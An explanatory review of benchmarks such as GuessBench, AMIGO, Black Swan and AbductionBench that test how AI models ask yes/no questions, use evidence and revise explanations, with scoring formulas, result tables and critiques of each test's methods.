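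The researchers used 1,500 real images and 500 artificial ones for each of nine subjects. To make the artificial images, GPT-4o-mini listed features and an image generator produced pictures from the lists. Five subjects (cities, faces, kitchens, living rooms and natural scenes) require attention to small visual differences. The other four (animals, traffic, vehicles and occupations) also require general knowledge, such as what a vehicle is for.

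The oracle is built from AI models. A small language model first checks whether the player has asked a yes/no question, named an image or done neither. The oracle then tries to answer from the target's list of features. If the list isn't enough, it uses a detailed caption and the image.

To check the oracle, people judged its replies in 100 sampled cases for each tested model and found 94% to 100% of the replies reasonable. Some of the published rates, such as 98.71%, can't be a count out of 100, so they probably refer to single replies instead of whole games. If so, an oracle that is right 98% of the time gives five right answers in a row in only 90% of games, and one wrong answer will often rule out the target. Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each model's accuracy by the oracle's reliability, but at 98% that multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02. Models may therefore have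 lost some games because of the oracle's errors.

### What a score of 0.70 means

The GuessBench score combines accuracy with speed:

S = A × (1 + R + P) / 3

A is the share of games in which the model names the right image, after the correction for oracle errors. R and P depend on T, the number of questions in a game, and are averages over all games. For a pool of eight images and a limit of ten turns, they are

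R = average of e^(−(T − 3)/7)

P = average of e^(−max(0, T − 8)/8).

The 3 in the first formula is the number of questions needed to get from eight images to one if each question halves the pool. The 8 in the second is the number of images, because a model that needs more questions than that would do better asking about the images one by one.

| Questions before a correct guess | R | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
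| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

A model could therefore score 0.70 by being right 70% of the time after three questions, 76% after five, or 98% after ten, so the score is not a success rate.

The score is also a weak measure of how good the questions are. Suppose a model always asks about a feature that only one of the remaining images has. This is the slowest sensible strategy, but with eight images it never takes more than seven questions. A model that played this way without mistakes would always find the target and score about 0.95. Inefficient questions alone therefore can't produce a low score. A low-scoring model must also be misjudging images, asking questions that rule nothing out, losing track of the answers or stopping at the wrong time.

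### The results

Liu and colleagues tested 20 models, with 100 games for each type of image. Thirteen averaged less than 0.40. The table shows six of the 20.

| Model | Real images | Small visual differences | General knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiMo-VL | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
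| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| All 20 models | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The two smallest InternVL models scored just under 0.10. Picking an image at random after three questions would earn 0.125, so they gained nothing from asking.

The researchers conclude from the lower scores on kitchens and faces that models are better at using knowledge than at seeing. But eight kitchens also look more alike than eight animals do, so the similarity of the images may explain the gap better than the kind of skill involved.

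The Qwen models at the top of the table may have an advantage because Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the captions that the oracle uses. If a related model describes a sofa the way Qwen2.5-VL-7B does, it will agree with the oracle more often, whether or not a person would.

### Where the games go wrong

In GuessBench's full-information condition, the model receives a complete description of the target and has to pick the matching image. Large models got more than 90% right, while a 3-billion-parameter model got less than half. With neither a description nor questions, accuracy was close to the 12.5% expected by chance. When the models had to ask questions, they averaged about 54%, up to 29 points lower than with the description. These averages seem to come from a few of the 20 models, of different sizes.

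Like Conan's ideal explorer, this condition separates finding evidence from using it. The small model fails mainly because it can't match a description to an image, so better questions would not have helped it much. The large models lose most of their points for other reasons, but their 90% doesn't rule out poor perception. A full description mentions many features, so a model can overlook several and still pick the right image. In the game, it may need to notice the one feature that separates two similar kitchens.

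Liu and colleagues edited single features of the images and reran the games to test how much small differences matter. Scores fell by 15.8% on average. Even occasional misperceptions add up over a game. A model that judges each feature of the target correctly 95% of the time will wrongly eliminate the target in nearly one game in five by the fourth question. Editing may also leave fewer differences to ask about, so part of the drop could come from the questions rather than misperception.

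GuessBench doesn't grade individual questions, but other researchers do this by measuring information in bits. If a fraction p of the remaining candidates would get the answer "yes", the answer is worth on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Finding one image among eight takes three bits of information. A question that splits the eight evenly is worth one bit. MiMo-VL's bookshelf question, which split them two to six, was worth 0.81 bits. A question about a feature that only one image has is worth 0.54 bits.

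*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in two games without pictures. One was a text version of *Guess Who?*, in which GPT-4o found the hidden character 62% of the time. Its success rate rose to 90% when the researchers added a program that picked the most informative of the model's proposed questions and tracked the remaining candidates. Because the game had no pictures, GPT-4o's failures came from choosing questions and tracking answers.

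Their other game, a version of *Battleship*, helps separate those two problems. One player looks for hidden ships and can either shoot at a square or ask a partner a yes/no question. Picking more informative questions raised GPT-4o's targeting score, which was 0.45 out of 1, by less than 0.03. When the program also worked out where to shoot and when to ask, the score rose to 0.78. GPT-4o had been getting useful answers but not turning them into good shots.

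### Knowing when to stop

In GuessBench, the first four questions produced 77.3% of the models' total progress in narrowing down the images, and the next six produced the remaining 22.7%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models get worse at gathering and combining evidence as the game goes on. But some slowing is unavoidable, because a perfect player would make all its progress in the first three questions.

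Models often kept asking questions when only one image fit the answers, which is better evidence of a stopping problem. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B eliminate images after each answer. They then rescored each game as if the model had stopped when one image was left and guessed that image. This raised the scores of four models by 51.7% on average, and larger models gained less.

Asking fewer questions can't explain all of that gain. Even if a model had used all ten turns in every game and could have stopped after three, its score for each correct guess would rise by only about 40%, from 0.72 to 1.00. The rest must come from more correct guesses, because the procedure also replaces the model's choice with the image that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not ruled out. At least some of the tested models asked questions good enough to identify the target but then named a different image, so they failed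 to keep track of the evidence as much as they failed to stop.

Training a model to reason at length before it responds helped with both problems. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version, and the thinking version of Kimi-VL scored 0.32, compared with 0.22. In thinking mode, models found more targets with fewer questions. Liu and colleagues also highlight MiMo-VL's 76% lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but those two models may differ in other ways besides this training. Telling a model to reason step by step helped less than training it to do so.

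The smallest model gained more from aids meant to improve its perception. One was a list of features to look for, such as the cabinet colour or flooring type in a kitchen. But that list also suggests what to ask, so the gain doesn't show that the model saw the images better.

### People and newer models

GuessBench has no human score. Nineteen of its 20 models are open models from 2025, and the other is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on it, but related tests give some idea of what to expect from them. *AMIGO* (2026) is a newer test of a similar kind.

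In *Battleship*, 42 people played the same boards as the models. GPT-5 matched or beat the average person, and both GPT-5 and the people asked about eight of the 15 questions allowed, keeping some for later in the game. The weaker models used 14 or 15 and asked most of them at the start. The models received the boards as text, so the result shows that a 2025 model could ask questions as well as people do when it didn't have to interpret an image.

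People did clearly better than language models when the evidence came from an unreliable source. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions about an image they couldn't see by querying a small vision-language model that could. The small model answered each query five times, and the questioner saw one answer along with how many of the five agreed with it. In one case, the small model kept answering that a woman was behind a man, but it also described the two as walking arm in arm. A careful questioner would conclude that they were probably side by side.

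People got between 69% and 92% right, depending on the type of question and the witness. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, got 67.7%. Part of the human lead comes from Nguyen and colleagues keeping only questions that at least one person had solved under the same conditions. But people also questioned the witness differently. They opened by asking for a general description 97% of the time, compared with 75% for Qwen3.5-122B and 38% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. After the first round, 23% of Qwen2.5-7B's questions asked the witness to confirm something, compared with 13% of people's. A witness who is wrong about the woman's position will often confirm the mistake if asked to, but asking what the couple are doing may expose it.

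The most detailed evidence on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other recent models comes from text. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems with a known number of missing facts, so they could separately record whether a model had collected enough to settle the answer and whether it answered correctly. In logic puzzles, the models almost always noticed that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked out the right pair more than 40% of the time. The models solved the puzzles when given the missing facts, so their weakness was in working out what to ask.

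A poor first question mattered less than giving up early. Models that asked a poor first question but a useful second one collected enough evidence almost as often as models that started well. Huang and colleagues also ran games of *Twenty Questions* and gave each finished dialogue to several models. Stronger models named the hidden object more often, so some of the weaker models had lost games even though their questions had drawn out enough information for a stronger model to name the object.

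These models tended to stop too early, whereas those in GuessBench often continued for too long. The two findings are compatible because in both cases the model misjudges whether its evidence is enough to answer the question. The direction of the mistake may depend on the task, since a model viewing eight images always has another detail to check, while a model solving a logic puzzle has no indication of how many facts it still needs.

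Current models with similar success rates also differ in how many turns they spend asking questions. In the text games of *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% in an average of 6.8 turns, while Claude 4.5 solved the same share in 12.9. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.9 turns but solved only 49%.

### When there is no list

GuessBench is a narrow test of abduction because the model only selects a hypothesis, from a closed list that always includes the right image. There is also no event to explain. Each answer either fits an image or rules it out, so the last remaining image must be the target if the answers were correct and the model judged the images correctly. This is closer to deduction than to inferring rain from a wet street, since a cleaning truck could also have wet the street.

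Showing the model a list of the remaining candidates can make a large difference. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models identify one of 40 large cities by asking up to 30 yes/no questions. In one version, the model saw the list of cities that were still possible, and in the other it saw only the questions and answers so far.

| Model | Games won with the list | Games won without it |
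|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 77% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not thinking | 100% | 81% |

The Qwen models did worse without the list, but thinking made up for most of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B did fairly well without either. The list supplies the candidates and removes each city that an answer rules out. Qwen3-8B's result without thinking suggests that supplying the candidates matters a great deal. Its questions gathered an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify one of 40 cities. Usually only one or two cities could have been left, yet the model came up with the right one in just 8% of games.

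Situation puzzles are closer to everyday abduction, since they start from a strange event and offer no list of explanations. *Interactive Benchmarks* includes 46 of them, with 20 rounds for questions and guesses. None of the six models tested solved any puzzle without asking questions. With questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30%, GPT-5-mini 17% and Qwen3-max 4%. The models tested were mostly smaller or faster versions of those available in early 2026, so stronger ones may do better. But the low scores suggest that success at picking from eight images would not carry over to cases where the model has to come up with the explanation itself.

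All these games also rely on an oracle that already knows the answer. Someone trying to explain a puddle in the kitchen usually has nobody like that to ask, and may need someone to pull out the dishwasher so they can see behind it. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of this by checking whether a vision-language model will ask a user to move an object that is blocking its view.

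## Does a correct final guess show that the evidence was used?

Someone who sees only a close-up of the kitchen puddle and blames the dog will be right 30% of the time. Someone who first finds that the water is clear and that the puddle is near the left wall will also blame the dog, and will be right every time. If the dog did it, both answers are correct, and a test that counts correct answers gives them the same score, but only the second is supported, meaning that the evidence gathered singles it out.

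Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested a text model, Qwen3-32B, on tables of five candidates with one value missing. The model had to name the only candidate that qualified or report that it could not establish one. It could look up the missing value, and its instructions forbade guessing. Each table had two hidden versions, and the missing value made the obvious answer right in one and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases, the model named a candidate without looking up the value it needed. It was right in 11 of them and wrong in 10, about what a coin toss would give.

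Bronder's program could identify those 21 answers without knowing the truth by trying every value the missing field could hold and checking whether the right answer changed. This is harder with pictures, because someone first has to decide what each picture shows.

### Finding the hidden dress

Min Wang and Ata Mahjoubfar of the retail company Target released *AMIGO* in March 2026 and have since revised it. A model sees between 6 and more than 40 catalogue photographs of similar dresses and tries to identify the hidden one by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. The oracle, another AI model, looks at the hidden dress and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". AMIGO resembles GuessBench but also checks whether the answers support the final guess.

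The rules bar questions about obvious features such as colour, pattern and sleeve length, so the model has to ask about details like a wrap front or a ruffled hem. It also can't refer to photographs by number or try one value of a feature after another, such as asking about a V-neck and then a square neck. A question that breaks a rule gets the reply "skip" and uses up a turn. The model is told to guess only when one dress is left, and it loses if it hasn't guessed after 20 questions.

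The researchers built each gallery by picking a dress and adding others that share at least a set fraction of its features. This threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. Fewer dresses pass a higher threshold, so the average gallery shrinks from 26 dresses at 0.3 to seven at 0.8. Raising the threshold therefore makes the dresses harder to tell apart but also makes a lucky guess more likely.

### Replaying the questions

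To verify a game, a program goes through the answered questions in order and puts each one to the tested model again, this time about every candidate dress. It uses three wordings of the question. The majority reply is the model's judgement of that dress, and its confidence, c, is the share of the three replies that agree. If any reply is "unsure", c is 0.5. The program then does the following:

1. If all three replies contradict the oracle's answer, it removes the dress.
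2. Otherwise the dress stays and gains c points if the majority reply matches the oracle's answer, or 1 − c points if it doesn't.
3. After the last question, the game passes only if the hidden dress has more points than any other remaining dress.

Suppose there are four dresses and A is the hidden one. The model asks whether the dress has a wrap front (yes) and whether it has a ruffled hem (no).

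| Dress | Replies on wrap front (oracle: yes) | Points | Replies on ruffled hem (oracle: no) | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hidden) | yes, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, yes | 0.67 | **1.67** |
| B | yes, yes, yes | 1 | yes, yes, yes | – | removed |
| C | yes, no, no | 0.33 | no, no, no | 1 | **1.33** |
| D | no, no, no | – | not asked | – | removed |

Dress A has the highest score, so a guess of A passes the check and counts as verified. But if one more reply about A's hem had been "yes", A would have earned only 0.33 points for that question and tied with C at 1.33, which fails the check. With three "yes" replies, the program would have removed A. The model's questions and its guess would be the same in all three cases.

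In longer games, one dress or none may be left before the last question. The program then restores the previous group and uses the remaining questions only to award points, so later answers still count.

### Correct and verified guesses

Five open models played 770 games at each threshold up to 0.6 and 587 games at 0.8. Each cell shows the percentage of games with a correct guess, then the percentage with a correct guess that passed the check.

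| Similarity threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 36.1 / 25.2 | 41.9 / 27.9 | 41.7 / 26.6 | 38.3 / 18.6 | 25.0 / 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.8 / 3.0 | 15.8 / 8.8 | 22.6 / 14.2 | 21.0 / 11.7 | 12.7 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.6 / 7.4 | 12.7 / 10.8 | 12.1 / 8.4 | 13.1 / 8.3 | 10.2 / 2.9 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 3.6 / 1.3 | 7.4 / 2.7 | 10.5 / 6.4 | 14.2 / 6.4 | 19.0 / 7.6 |
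| Gemma4-12B | 6.9 / 4.9 | 7.5 / 4.9 | 7.4 / 4.4 | 9.1 / 5.7 | 7.8 / 2.7 |
| Random guess | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 14.5 |

At 0.4, a third of Gemma4-31B's correct guesses failed the check. At 0.8, more than two thirds of Qwen3.5-397B's did.

*AMIGO* labels correct guesses that fail its verification check "random-guess correct". At 0.8, this label is about right. If Gemma4-31B had picked at random in every game with an unverified guess, it would have been right in about 12% of all games, and it was actually right in 15.1%. At 0.4, however, random picks would have been right in only about 4% of all games, compared with the actual 14.0%. In many of those games, the model had probably narrowed the gallery to a few dresses before guessing, or the check failed when it should have passed.

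A model might also beat chance without asking anything by picking the most typical dress in the gallery, because the other dresses were all chosen to resemble the hidden one. GuessBench included games without questions, and the same control would be useful here.

Three models scored below chance at the 0.8 threshold, partly because a game without a guess counts as a loss. Qwen3.5-397B made no guess in 55% of these games, but it was right 23% of the time when it did guess. Qwen3-VL always guessed, so its 12.7% score is the accuracy of its guesses, which is no better than chance.

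The researchers switched thinking off for every model in the table except Step3-VL-10B, because the Qwen models' reasoning sometimes never ended and Gemma's was too slow. In an extra run with thinking on at a threshold of 0.8, Gemma4-31B got 22.4% right and 7.5% verified, slightly lower than with thinking off, though the difference could be chance. Thinking helped in GuessBench, and it might help here at lower thresholds, where the dresses differ more. The researchers tested no closed models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

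### Turns lost to the rules

Supported guesses did not always take longer. At 0.4, Gemma4-31B's correct guesses came after six turns on average whether or not they passed the check. A very short game is a clearer sign that a guess lacked support. At 0.3, Qwen3-VL's wrong guesses came after 3.6 turns on average, compared with 9.6 turns in its verified games. About half of the turns in the games with wrong guesses broke a rule, which left about two usable answers, and two answers can at best cut 26 dresses to six or seven.

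Gemma4-12B had the opposite problem. It averaged about 18 turns and made no guess in more than half of its games. Depending on the threshold, 42% to 54% of its turns broke a rule, compared with 10% to 13% for Gemma4-31B. Qwen3.5-397B also lost many turns this way. In one game with 14 dresses, it established that the hidden dress had a wrap front, a V-neck, a slit, gathered fabric and a hem longer at the back. It then spent its last nine turns asking about combinations of these features, such as a V-neck with a slit, and never guessed.

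That game shows a failure to use evidence, but other lost turns may only show trouble following instructions. The rule against trying several values of a feature also blocks useful questions, because a model that gets "no" for a V-neck can't find out what neckline the dress does have. The program that enforces the rules rejects questions about jackets and matching hair accessories, although the model's instructions don't mention these restrictions.

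Human reviewers agreed with this program on 94% of 1,000 questions. *AMIGO* describes 51 of the 60 disagreements as rule-breaking questions that the program let through. But it also reports 86% precision and 97% recall for the program. On the usual definitions, 14% of the questions the program rejected were acceptable, and it missed only 3% of the bad ones. The 51 disagreements would then be acceptable questions that the program rejected, and the model lost a turn for each.

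### What passing and failing show

A correct guess should fail the check if the questions didn't single out the dress. It can also fail because the model's judgements are unstable, as the hem example shows. *AMIGO* acknowledges that its check is "model-relative" and that passing it doesn't prove the model saw the dresses correctly.

The replay format may add to the instability, because the model compares a whole gallery during the game but answers yes/no questions about one dress at a time in the replay. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that open models had answered correctly in their own words and asked them again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. Three models from 2025 failed at least one of these versions for more than 15% of the questions. Another problem is that when the oracle answers "unsure", the formula, taken literally, removes every dress about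 which the model gives three firm replies, because neither "yes" nor "no" matches "unsure".

Replaying the questions with the oracle's judgements as well as the model's would help separate the causes. If the oracle's judgements singled out the hidden dress and the model's didn't, the questions were good and the model's perception was probably at fault.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the model used the evidence either. The program tracks the candidates and adds up the points, so a pass shows only that the answers and the model's separate judgements point to the hidden dress. The model may have guessed without combining them.

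Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found that models can judge each fact correctly and still combine them incorrectly. They showed models eight cards, each with an item's cost, weight and other properties, and asked for three items that fit a budget and could go together. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly on its own, but only 20% of its selections met all the conditions. This rose to 34% when it received the same facts as text, so poor vision was only part of the problem. The gap is probably smaller in AMIGO, where the model can apply each answer to one dress at a time and doesn't have to search through combinations.

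AMIGO puts all wrong guesses in one category, so its results don't show how many times a model had the evidence and didn't use it. Counting the wrong guesses where the replay points to the hidden dress could give that number.

### Using an outside judge

Other tests check whether the evidence supports an answer without relying on the tested model's own perception. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites. For each of 220 requests, people listed what an agent would have to see on screen to justify an answer. Another AI model then compared the agent's screenshots with this list and with the claims in its answer. The table gives results for the 70 requests in English.

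| Agent | Task completed | Also saw the required evidence | Also made only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Claude | 80% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT | 70% | 61% | 51% |

Claude completed more tasks than GPT but supported a smaller share of its answers. On the 150 Korean requests, Claude completed 74% and GPT 57%, but Claude gave supported answers to 30% and GPT to 27%. In one case, an agent reported that the health site WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition, but the page it had reached showed only loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout".

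The middle column separates two faults that AMIGO's check combines. An agent may never find the evidence, or may find it but claim more than it shows. Three annotators reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which the judge had found evidence missing, and all three agreed with the judge in 25. The standard is strict, though, and may reject a reasonable answer that combines what is on the page with common sense.

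*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses scientific figures with several panels as the evidence. Models chose one of four answers and gave a brief explanation, which GPT-6 Astra compared with human-checked facts. Across 15 models, the share of correct answers with an explanation that contradicted the figure ranged from 8% to 57%. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, picked the right answer about T-cells but confused the treated samples with the controls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on answers alone (72% to 71%), but lower when the explanation also had to be right (57% to 63%).

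A wrong explanation is a reason to distrust a model's answer, but the explanation, like the written reasoning in AbductionBench, may not show how the model reached that answer.

### Changing the evidence

Changing an answer tests more directly whether a model uses it. *AMIGO* took games that a model had won and that had passed the check, reversed one of the oracle's yes/no answers, and let the model continue from there. Averaged over the five thresholds, Gemma4-31B still found the dress 59% of the time, Qwen3-VL 52%, Qwen3.5-397B 37%, Gemma4-12B 34% and Step3-VL-10B 30%. Some of these averages include results from very few games. For example, Step3-VL-10B had only about ten verified games at the 0.3 threshold.

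The rule against repeated questions makes recovery harder than it needs to be. The model can't repeat the question whose answer was reversed, so it has to notice that the false answer conflicts with others. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, the questioner can see how consistent each answer is. Telling Qwen3.5-122B to track how likely each option was, and to answer only when sufficiently certain, raised its accuracy on questions about charts from about 46% to 60%. Weaker models mostly did as well or better with a standard prompt.

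False answers also occur in AMIGO's ordinary games. A fashion expert agreed with the oracle on 95.2% of 500 answers, and a second AI model agreed with it on 90.8% of 3,327. Even at 95.2% agreement, about a quarter of six-answer games would include at least one answer that the expert disputes. The oracle also runs on Qwen3-VL, one of the five tested models, which may give that model an advantage.

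A high recovery rate doesn't show that a model uses the oracle's answers, because a model that ignored the oracle and always picked the same dress would also recover every time. A more informative test is to change the evidence so that a different guess becomes correct and see whether the model's guess changes too.

Bronder tested whether changing the evidence changed the answer, using 33 unsupported answers from a run of 512, which Qwen3-32B had given without looking up the missing value. Starting from the point where the model had answered, he supplied look-up results that differed from each other by a single character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the result contradicted them, and kept all 33 when the result supported them or gave no information. In these cases, the model could use the evidence but had not looked for it. Gemma 4 looked up the missing value all 512 times, so it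 gave no unsupported answers to test. An equivalent test in AMIGO would replace the oracle's answers with ones that fit another dress in the gallery and check whether the model picks that dress.

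## Do models revise an explanation when new evidence arrives?

In Bronder's tests, a single looked-up value could prove an answer wrong, and Qwen3-32B withdrew its answer whenever one did. Evidence about everyday events is rarely that decisive. Suppose a door is open and a valuable vase is missing from its stand. Theft is a good explanation until someone notices the vase in pieces on the floor. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that new facts can overturn even if the old facts remain true.

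*Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses the vase example to introduce a video-based test of defeasible reasoning.

### Three views of one accident

The test uses 1,655 short videos of accidents, pranks and other surprises from a collection of YouTube "fail" clips. Half of them last less than nine seconds. A program cut each video into a beginning, a surprising event and an aftermath, and the test has three tasks that reveal different amounts:

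- In Forecaster, the model sees the beginning and predicts what will happen next.
- In Detective, it sees the beginning and the aftermath and explains the hidden event.
- In Reporter, it sees the whole video and explains what happened.

For each video, an annotator watched the beginning and wrote three guesses about the event. After watching the aftermath, they marked which guesses still held and replaced the others. They then watched the event, checked their explanations again and described what had happened. Chinchure and colleagues turned these guesses and verdicts into 15,469 questions. Each task has one written-answer question per video, for a total of 4,965 across the tasks. Detective and Reporter also have 3,825 multiple-choice questions with three explanations each, and 6,679 yes/no questions about whether a single explanation holds.

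In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree, and the ornaments fly towards a woman, who falls. From only the beginning and the aftermath, the best of the three options is that he hit both the woman and the tree. A model should choose this explanation in Detective but reject it in Reporter, because the full video shows that the pillow hit only the tree. Instead, all six models chose an option in Detective in which the man himself falls over, and agreed in Reporter that he had hit the woman.

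Detective gives credit for the explanation that best fits the visible evidence, even if it later turns out to be false. This suits a test of abduction better than an answer key based on what really happened would. For some videos, the full footage disproved every explanation the annotator had held at the Detective stage. GPT-4o chose the expected option on 57% of the questions about these videos and 67% of the questions about the other videos.

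### Choosing, judging and writing

| Task | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective, choice of three | 90.0% | 65.1% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Detective, yes or no | 85.3% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 59.3% |
| Reporter, choice of three | 95.3% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Reporter, yes or no | 92.0% | 60.1% | 52.9% | 55.1% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because each is the higher score of two students who answered 100 to 150 questions. This inflation can't account for gaps of 16 to 32 points.

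When shown the whole video, GPT-4o got better at choosing between explanations but no better at judging a single one, while people improved at both. However, the two Reporter formats differ in difficulty. Annotators wrote many of the yes/no hypotheses after seeing the aftermath, so a false one may be wrong only in a detail, such as whom the pillow hit. The multiple-choice questions sometimes include a wrong option that is easy to rule out because it only describes the beginning of the video.

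The yes/no scores are also hard to interpret. On Detective, all six models scored between 58% and 63%. VideoChat2, a small open model, scored 63.0%, but it got only 30% of the three-option questions right, partly because a third of its replies to those questions did not name an option. A model that favours the more common answer could reach 63% on the yes/no questions with little reasoning.

Human raters scored the written answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In Forecaster, GPT-4o's predictions scored higher than people's (3.72 against 3.38). In Detective, where the explanation has to connect the beginning to the aftermath, people scored 4.11, GPT-4o 3.41 and the best model, VideoChat2, 3.60. In Reporter, the gap between people and the best model shrank to 0.15. The human answers covered only 20 videos, so these differences are rough estimates. The Detective gap did not appear in an automatic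 measure of similarity to the reference answers, on which GPT-4o scored 0.78 and people 0.77.

Chinchure and colleagues also tested how much LLaVA-Video would benefit from better perception. Giving it human-written descriptions of the beginning and the aftermath raised its score on 150 Detective questions from 58.6% to 65.0%. Adding a human-written comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%, but some of these comparisons included part of the reasoning the model was supposed to do. In one video, a man removes a box of wine bottles, and the correct answer is that the other boxes then fall to the floor. The comparison for that video includes the fact that the shelf has tipped and its contents are all over the floor. Even with this help, the model scored more than 20 points below humans.

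Expectations about familiar objects caused some of GPT-4o's errors. For example, when shown a garbage truck lifting a tree, it chose the option in which the truck goes on to collect trash. The truck actually malfunctioned and dropped the tree.

None of this shows whether a model would revise its own explanation. According to the preprint *Black Swan* (2024), each question was a separate conversation and annotators wrote the hypotheses, so a model in Reporter had never proposed or endorsed the explanation it was judging. To revise a hypothesis, a model must recognise that it no longer fits, but a model might do this well with someone else's hypothesis and still keep its own.

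### The same culprit at every turn

AbductionBench (November 2026) includes a test in which models see their own earlier answers. The test is text-only, so it can show how a language model handles evidence that arrives in stages, but not whether a vision-language model would notice that evidence in a picture. Salimi and colleagues ran eight models on 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, science and detective stories, but only one of the datasets presents evidence in stages.

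That dataset contains real cyberattack cases, and the model has to name the group responsible. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the attackers' motives, their techniques and earlier incidents. The model receives them over four to six turns, usually four at a time, and names one group after each turn. Earlier evidence and answers stay in the conversation. Running eight models on 50 cases gave 400 episodes.

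The model named the same group at every turn in 78.5% of the episodes. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong. The published scores imply that the first answer was right in 74 episodes and the final answer in 79. The model therefore named the same wrong group at every turn in at least 242 episodes.

| Model | Right after the first turn | Right after the last turn |
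|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 40% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0% | 0% |

Frequently changing the answer didn't help either. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never found the right group.

### Is this anchoring?

Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation, giving it too much weight when later evidence arrives. But a model might keep its answer for at least two other reasons.

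Later evidence may do little to distinguish one explanation from another. The cyberattack cases present evidence in its original order. If the most distinctive facts come first and the later ones describe techniques that many groups use, even an ideal reasoner would seldom change its answer.

The model may also lack the knowledge to use the evidence. It can't use a technique to identify a group if it doesn't know that the group uses that technique. This is plausible because the best model was right in fewer than half of the cases.

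Researchers could separate anchoring from both alternatives by running each case in two fresh conversations, one with only the first turn's evidence and one with all the evidence at once. AbductionBench doesn't include this comparison. The difference in accuracy would show how much the later evidence helps a model that hasn't already given an answer. Gemini-3.8-Flash gained four points from the later evidence in the staged version. If it scored 70% with everything at once, staging would have lowered its accuracy by 26 points, and anchoring would be a likely cause. If it scored 45%, the gap would be only one point, leaving almost nothing for anchoring to explain.

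If the later evidence helps a model little, researchers could repeat both runs with a fact sheet on every group in the dataset. If the later evidence then helps, the model must have lacked that knowledge before. If it still doesn't help, the evidence itself probably adds little.

A further control would still present the evidence in stages but delete the model's earlier answers from the conversation. This would show whether the model's own answers or the order of the evidence keeps it from revising its explanation. One reason to suspect the answers is that *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that when models make a series of related judgements, their earlier answers influence the later ones. Within each model, this influence runs through a single pattern of internal activity, and suppressing that pattern left at most 14% of the influence in the 19 instruction-tuned models.

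### Invented words and answers that flip

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) removes both alternative explanations by generating logic problems about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so outside knowledge can't help or mislead the model. In a version with familiar words, the model would read that birds normally fly and that Tweety is a bird, and conclude that Tweety presumably flies. It would then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. A program works out the right answer after every new fact, so it is also certain when the answer should change.

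Some models still kept their first answers in conversations where the right answer changed, and the table shows how often. The first column covers chains of rules with exceptions, and the second covers properties that pass down from a category to its members.

| Model | Kept first answer, rules | Kept first answer, categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% |
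| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% |

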